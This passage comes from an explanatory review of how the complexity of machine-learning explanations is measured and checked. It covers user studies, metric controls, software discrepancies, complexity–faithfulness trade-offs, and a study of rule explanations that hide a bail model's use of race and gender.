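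The combination received the second-highest rating on both datasets, but its effect on accuracy was unclear. For individual answers, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points for reviews, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for census records. These intervals are consistent with either a small link or none. With 32 students and 2,166 answers, the experiment was too small to rule out moderate benefits for most methods, and it can't show whether the combination failed because it was too long.

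### Comparing automatic scores with human judgments

Researchers can also use a measure to score many existing explanations and check whether the scores correlate with people's responses. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) had 167 people rate 85 counterfactuals about mushrooms, obesity and heart disease for qualities such as understandability and satisfaction. They compared the ratings with seven automatic measures, including the number of changed features and the size of the change.

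Across all 85 counterfactuals, six of the measures had correlations with the combined rating below 0.1 in absolute value. The exception, with a correlation of 0.31, was a score for how much closer the changed case was to known cases with the new label than to cases with any other label. For mushrooms, several measures, including the number of changed features, correlated negatively with some of the ratings (−0.38 to −0.64). For obesity, most correlations were positive, and for heart disease, none was significant.

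Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms. But on their questionnaire, 1 meant "definitely yes" and 4 meant "definitely no", and they don't mention reversing the scale. If they didn't reverse it, the negative correlations they report mean that people preferred more changes. Either way, the relationship varies too much between datasets for the number of changes to substitute for people's opinions.

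Combining the measures didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with several prediction methods, and most predicted the ratings worse than guessing the average. The best result they highlight explained 33% of the variation in satisfaction with the heart-disease counterfactuals, but it was probably partly due to luck, because they tried so many combinations. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more.

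A low correlation can also mean that people don't want the simplest explanation. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), participants rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to +2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal. Measures such as size and entropy have no ideal middle value, so they always rank the smaller or lower-entropy explanation as better.

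In other settings, too, ratings are a poor substitute for performance. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to work out the goal of an agent that had learned by trial and error. Two explanation methods received similar ratings, but people's accuracy with them differed by about 20 percentage points. With one method, more confident people were right less often.

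In *From latent factors to language*, Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025) asked 326 people to rate a language model's explanations of film recommendations, each at most two sentences long. Some explanations drew on how the recommender combined typical users' tastes, and others on films the person had liked, which the recommender didn't directly use. People generally responded well to all types, so the ratings give little warning of an unfaithful explanation. In Hong and Roth's study with 28 people, explanations raised confidence much more than accuracy.

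To test a complexity score on such explanations, an experimenter could write a short and a long version with the same claims and ask people to predict the model's answers to new questions. If the long version also contained more information, the experimenter could not separate the effect of length from the effect of the added information.

### Which proxies have human evidence behind them

The evidence comes mostly from people who had little stake in the answer. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 crowdworkers for the rule-set experiments but kept only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who were already fairly good at logic puzzles. In the decision-tree study, a pilot with crowdworkers was too noisy to guide the search for a tree. Experts may also want something different, and the same paper cites a case in which doctors preferred longer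 trees to shorter ones.

Rules about aliens prevent participants from using what they already know, which makes the comparison fairer but removes an expert's main advantage. A loan officer might recognize at once that a rule makes no sense, but these experiments cannot measure that skill. The questions may also be unrealistic even when the data is real. Hase and Bansal edited reviews by computer, and some of the edited reviews are unlike anything a critic would write.

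How well people can simulate a model is only a proxy for how useful an explanation is to them. The apartment experiments show that people can get better at predicting a model without getting better at using it. Shymanski and colleagues also cite Buçinca and colleagues, who argue that neither ratings nor tests of people's understanding of a system are good predictors of how well people and AI perform together. To show that an explanation improves lending decisions, researchers therefore have to measure those decisions.

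Within these limits, the proxies have very different amounts of support:

| Proxy | Evidence from people |
|---|---|
| New concepts in a rule set | More concepts slowed people down in both versions of the experiment |
| Length of a rule set | Longer sets felt harder in both versions, with a clear effect on time in one |
| Repeated terms | No clear effect |
| Path length in a decision tree | Longer paths took people more time and led to more mistakes in Slack and colleagues' study |
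| Features in a linear model | With visible coefficients, people predicted a two-feature model better than an eight-feature one, but didn't make better use of it |
| Features changed by a counterfactual | Ratings only, with no consistent relationship |

Entropy, the Gini index and α-coverage are missing from the table because none of these experiments varied them while keeping the number of features the same. Saifullah and colleagues say their complexity scores assess how easily a user can interpret an explanation. Sun, like Bhatt and colleagues, justifies entropy by people's limited capacity to process information. Finding out whether the spread of the scores matters to readers would require an experiment like the one with the two points tables.

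## Checking a measure before reporting it

Most people who publish a complexity score won't have tested it on readers. They can still catch many mistakes with a computer:

1. Score control explanations, to catch measures that reward explanations without information.
2. Repeat the calculation with other settings, to catch results that depend on an arbitrary choice.
3. Run the software on an example with a known answer, to catch misprints and different formulas under one name.
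4. Repeat it with other datasets and models, to catch rankings that hold in only one place.
5. Compare several metrics of the same property, to catch conclusions that rest on a single metric.
6. Measure faithfulness too, to catch explanations that are simple but wrong.

### Explanations that should fail

The *User guidelines* for Quantus, an open-source library of metrics, recommend a random explanation as a control. Two other useful controls are a constant explanation, which gives every feature the same score, and one that gives the whole score to one random feature.

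The table applies these controls to the lender's refusal. For the last column, we reset each feature to its reference value in turn, which changes the total by 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 points. We then correlate these changes with the explanation's scores.

| Explanation | Entropy (bits) | Correlation with the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Real scores | 1.875 | 1 |
| Real scores in random order | 1.875 | 0 on average |
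| Equal scores | 2.32 | undefined |
| Whole score on a random feature | 0 | 0 on average |

Entropy fails this check, as expected, because it uses only the scores. The correlation passes, but only on average. One random order in five leaves income's score in place, and all of those orders have a correlation of at least 0.71. A single random control can therefore have a high correlation by chance, so using a hundred is better. The constant explanation has no defined correlation because its scores don't vary. Software may report an error, print a zero or silently skip such cases, so its behavior is worth checking.

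Constant explanations matter most for measures of stability, because an explanation that never changes is perfectly stable. Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, came across a similar problem when comparing explanations of why a model is uncertain about a prediction. Their procedure isn't valid for explanation methods that involve random sampling, so they included two such methods, SHAP and LIME, and expected good metrics to give them poor scores.

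On a wine dataset with 11 features, SHAP gave the features almost equal scores, with an entropy of 2.38 nats out of a possible 2.40. Repeating the calculation with a different random seed put the features in an unrelated order, with a rank correlation of 0.005. But cosine similarity, a second measure of repeatability, was 0.96, because any two vectors of nearly equal positive numbers point in almost the same direction. SHAP also had the best stability score of the five methods, 4.5 (lower is better), while the three methods that suit the procedure scored 24 or more.

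*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer et al., 2023) introduces MetaQuantus, a more systematic test of metrics. The test adds noise to an image or to a network's weights. Weak noise, which leaves the predicted label unchanged, should not affect a metric's scores or its ranking of explanation methods. Strong noise, which changes the label, should change the scores and make them worse. MetaQuantus averages the results of these four checks, each scored between 0 and 1.

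On 206 ImageNet photographs, entropy scored 0.56 and the Gini index 0.64, while the best of the ten metrics tested scored 0.70. A fake metric that returns the same scores whatever the input would get 0.5, because it passes both tests with weak noise and fails both with strong noise. Entropy did barely better, rating the explanation as worse in only 23% of cases after strong noise in the image and 12% after strong noise in the weights.

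A broken network may have a simple explanation, so this isn't necessarily a fault in entropy as a measure of complexity. Conversely, Hedström and colleagues stress that a reliable metric can still measure the wrong thing.

### Settings that change the answer

Quantus' developers list three settings that usually affect results strongly: how a test alters the input, whether and how it normalizes the scores, and whether it uses their signs. The entropy of the lender's refusal ranged from 0.70 to 2.375 bits, depending on the reference income and on how the features were split or grouped. If changing the settings reverses the ranking of two explanations, a report should include that reversal instead of presenting one explanation as better.

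Another such setting, in faithfulness tests, is whether to track the raw score that many networks first calculate for a label or the probability they convert it to. DEEL's *API* documentation for Xplique, another library of metrics, says that researchers don't agree on which to use and that the choice affects which explanation methods rank best.

Measuring the drop in raw score or in probability can change which method ranks higher. Suppose a network's raw scores for two images are 10 and 1. Removing the features that method A ranks highest lowers the scores to 6 and 1, while removing method B's lowers them to 9 and −1. Method A causes the larger average drop in raw score, 2 compared with 1.5. But if the scores are converted to probabilities with the sigmoid function, as is usual for yes-or-no labels, the average drop is only 0.001 for A and 0.23 for B. This is because the first image's probability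 stays close to 1 in both cases, and only method B changes the second image's score.

### Software and printed formulas

The refusal can also be used to test software, which should give an entropy of 1.875 bits (1.30 nats) and a Gini index of 0.425. Quantus' developers warn that their versions of metrics may differ from the originals. Researchers often don't publish their code, and some papers omit settings or part of a metric's definition.

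Even papers that use the same library can print different formulas for the same measure. Hedström and colleagues used Quantus to calculate "sparseness", which is higher when the scores are more concentrated, and so did *NObSP* (Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez, 2026). The table compares the formulas they print with the ordinary Gini index, for d features.

| Formula | Refusal | One share of 0.6 and four of 0.1 | Whole score on one feature |
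|---|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 0.425 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Hedström and colleagues: Gini index / (d − 1) | 0.106 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Caicedo and colleagues: 1 − (sum of absolute scores) / (√d × square root of the sum of squares) | 0.228 | 0.293 | 0.553 |

The refusal scores as more concentrated than the explanation with one share of 0.6 under the first two formulas, but less concentrated under the third. The second formula may be a misprint, since Hedström and colleagues describe the metric as the Gini index, and the formula can't exceed 0.000007 for an image with 150,528 values. Unless the definition in Quantus changed between the two studies, at least one of the printed formulas doesn't match what the software calculated.

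It also helps to look for results that can't both be right. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) measured how much explanations change when the input changes slightly, and reported both the average and the largest change over 20 altered inputs. For LIME and one group of accurate models, the average was 0.181 and the largest was 0.172. The largest of 20 numbers can't be smaller than their average, so the two metrics must have used different inputs or settings, although the paper describes the same procedure for both.

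### Other datasets and models

Klein, Lüth and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons, LATEC, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). They applied 17 explanation methods to networks that classify images, 3D volumes and point clouds (objects represented by points in space), using three datasets and three networks for each type of data. They scored 326,790 heatmaps with 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, 6 for stability and 3 for complexity.

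The rankings of explanation methods usually carried over to other datasets and networks with the same type of input, but often not to another type. Expected Gradients, a variant of SHAP, ranked last on all three complexity metrics for images, but its average rank for volumes was 7.

Even the direction of an effect may differ between studies. SmoothGrad, which averages heatmaps over noisy copies of an image, made heatmaps less complex in LATEC, but it came last on three measures of concentration in the comparison by Myana and colleagues.

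Comparing datasets can also reveal that a measure mostly reflects something other than complexity. Pereira and colleagues calculated entropy, without dividing it by its maximum, for 32 datasets with between 4 and 1,776 features. Entropy had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of features. They think this may explain why more accurate models had explanations with higher entropy, so the pattern may not mean that accurate models are harder to explain.

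Schiller and colleagues checked whether a metric ranks the explanation methods in the same order across cases. The table shows the average rank correlation between cases.

| Metric | Wine data | Images of digits |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Deletion test of faithfulness | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Stability when the input changes | 0.14 | 0.28 |

A researcher who had tried the deletion test only on the wine data would have thought it the most consistent of the three. On the same data, a few extreme cases dominated the average of the stability metric, so Schiller and colleagues advise against using the average at all.

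### Agreement between metrics

Klein and colleagues also tested whether metrics meant to measure the same property ranked an explanation method more consistently than random ranks. For four of the methods, the metrics were more consistent than random in only about 27% of cases, and chance alone would produce 10% at the significance level used. For three others, including Expected Gradients, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. A researcher who uses one or two metrics could therefore reach opposite conclusions about some methods, depending on which metrics they choose.

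In one example, Pereira and colleagues used three methods to explain logistic regressions, random forests and boosted trees. The table shows averages for models with an F1 score between 0.85 and 0.90, on cases that all the models classified correctly.

| Explanation method | Faithfulness Estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) | Average change (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
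| Feature Ablation | 0.91 | 0.542 | 0.14 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.37 | 0.563 | 1.25 |
| LIME | −0.08 | 0.548 | 0.24 |

Faithfulness Estimate and Selectivity both measure faithfulness by removing features, but LIME does far worse than Kernel SHAP on Faithfulness Estimate and slightly better on Selectivity. Feature Ablation has a built-in advantage on Faithfulness Estimate because it scores each feature by how much the output changes when that feature is removed, and the metric then checks those scores against almost the same changes. Pereira and colleagues point this out and consider Selectivity a fairer comparison.

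Schiller and colleagues designed two metrics to measure whether extra uncertainty in the model or in a feature shows up in the features' scores. On the wine data, correlations between the two metrics ranged from −0.11 to 0.09. The researchers conclude that the metrics capture different aspects of the property. A report should therefore name the metric, not only the property.

Agreement between metrics can mislead too. LATEC's three complexity metrics (entropy, the Gini index and effective complexity) agreed almost perfectly on images. But all three treat each pixel separately, and they rated heatmaps made of a few smooth patches as more complex than ones made of scattered pixels. Klein and colleagues thought the patches looked simpler, and they recommend new metrics or careful user studies. The agreement also did not hold on volumes, where two of the metrics ranked one method second and the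 third ranked it twelfth.

Quantus raises the more basic objection that a metric may not measure what its inventor claims. Its example is "using entropy as an operationalisation of explanation complexity".

### Short rules that left out race and gender

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) shows what can happen when a simple explanation agrees with the model but leaves out what matters. Lakkaraju and Bastani asked 47 law students which features a model for bail decisions should use. The students most often rejected race and gender, and the features they most often wanted were previous time in jail and missed court dates.

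The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. They wrote three explanations of it as nested rules, using a program that limits the number and length of rules. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
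|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with jail and missed court dates only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is very large. Neither a complexity score nor the usual fidelity score would have revealed the problem. Rules that leave out race and gender can still match the model's answer for almost every real defendant, because other features in the data carry information about both.

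Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even perfect agreement with the model does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful. In their proof, two features always have the same value, but the model uses one and the explanation uses the other. Changing only one of the two would expose the mistake. For the bail model, changing only a defendant's race would change the model's answer for some defendants, but never the answer from the last two explanations. A report should therefore state which test of faithfulness it used.

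In a follow-up, six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, for instance by race or gender. Only one trusted the model.

### Plotting complexity against faithfulness

A plot of complexity against faithfulness shows which explanations are worth considering. One can discard an explanation if another is both simpler and more faithful by more than the sampling error. The remaining explanations form the Pareto-optimal set, as in searches for simple and accurate models.

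Caicedo and colleagues report the figures for such a plot. They compared four heatmap methods. Their deletion score is the average drop in the label's probability as they mask the highest-ranked patches of the image, so higher is better. The table shows the results for one network on two datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10: sparseness | CIFAR-10: deletion | TinyImageNet: sparseness | TinyImageNet: deletion |
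|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.258 | 0.629 | 0.404 | 0.718 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.259 | 0.610 | 0.373 | 0.699 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.695 | 0.632 |
| NObSP-CAM | 0.264 | 0.611 | 0.375 | 0.697 |

On CIFAR-10, Eigen-CAM beats the other three on both measures. On TinyImageNet, GradCAM beats GradCAM++ and NObSP-CAM on both, so the choice is between GradCAM, which is more faithful by this test, and Eigen-CAM, which is sparser. Across all 12 combinations of network and dataset, Eigen-CAM has the lowest average deletion score.

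A single weighted score would hide this choice. With equal weights on TinyImageNet, Eigen-CAM gets 0.66 and GradCAM 0.56, and a reader who sees only these numbers can't tell that Eigen-CAM did worst on faithfulness. GradCAM scores higher if sparseness has a weight below 23%. The data don't determine the right weight, because it depends on how much faithfulness a particular reader can give up.

LATEC shows the risk of selecting explanations by complexity alone. On images, all three complexity metrics ranked layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) first, but 10 of the 11 faithfulness metrics ranked it 11th or lower out of 17. Klein and colleagues explain that LRP tends to give importance to very few pixels and misses others that matter. Expected Gradients, which came last for complexity, was among the best methods for faithfulness.

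Optimizing a complexity score directly makes this problem worse, because any explanation with a single feature has an entropy of zero. Requiring the explanation to agree with the model helps, but it may not be enough. Lakkaraju and Bastani adapted a program that maximizes a weighted sum of simplicity and agreement. They got it to produce misleading rules just by banning race and gender and adding a reward for features that people wanted to see.

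It is safer to set a minimum faithfulness first, look for the simplest explanation that meets it, and then check the result with a faithfulness test that the search didn't use. The last step matters because a method can reduce complexity without substantially improving faithfulness or stability, as SmoothGrad did with heatmaps in LATEC's results.

### What to report

Official texts leave most of these choices open. The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain high-risk decisions. NIST, the US standards institute, published four principles for explainable AI in 2021, including that explanations should be accurate and understandable to their audience. Neither text sets a complexity measure or a threshold.

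US lending rules come closer to setting a number of reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B, which covers refusal notices, requires no fixed number but advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. In the lender's refusal, the top four features account for 94% of the importance. Standards bodies such as ISO/IEC revise their documents, so anyone who reports a measure for an audit should check the current editions.

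The template below uses the lender's refusal as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Object | Five feature scores that explain one refusal, not the whole model |
| Reader | The refused applicant, who has no training in statistics |
| Task | Decide what to change before applying again |
| Formula | Entropy of the absolute attribution shares, logarithm to base 2: 1.875 bits |
| Settings | Reference income £50,000 (with £35,000, the entropy is 2.12 bits); no grouping; name and version of the software |
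| Controls | Scores in random order: 1.875 bits; equal scores: 2.32 bits; one random feature: 0 bits |
| Faithfulness | Resetting each feature to its reference value changes the total by exactly its score |
| Human evidence | None: no applicant has tried to use the scores |
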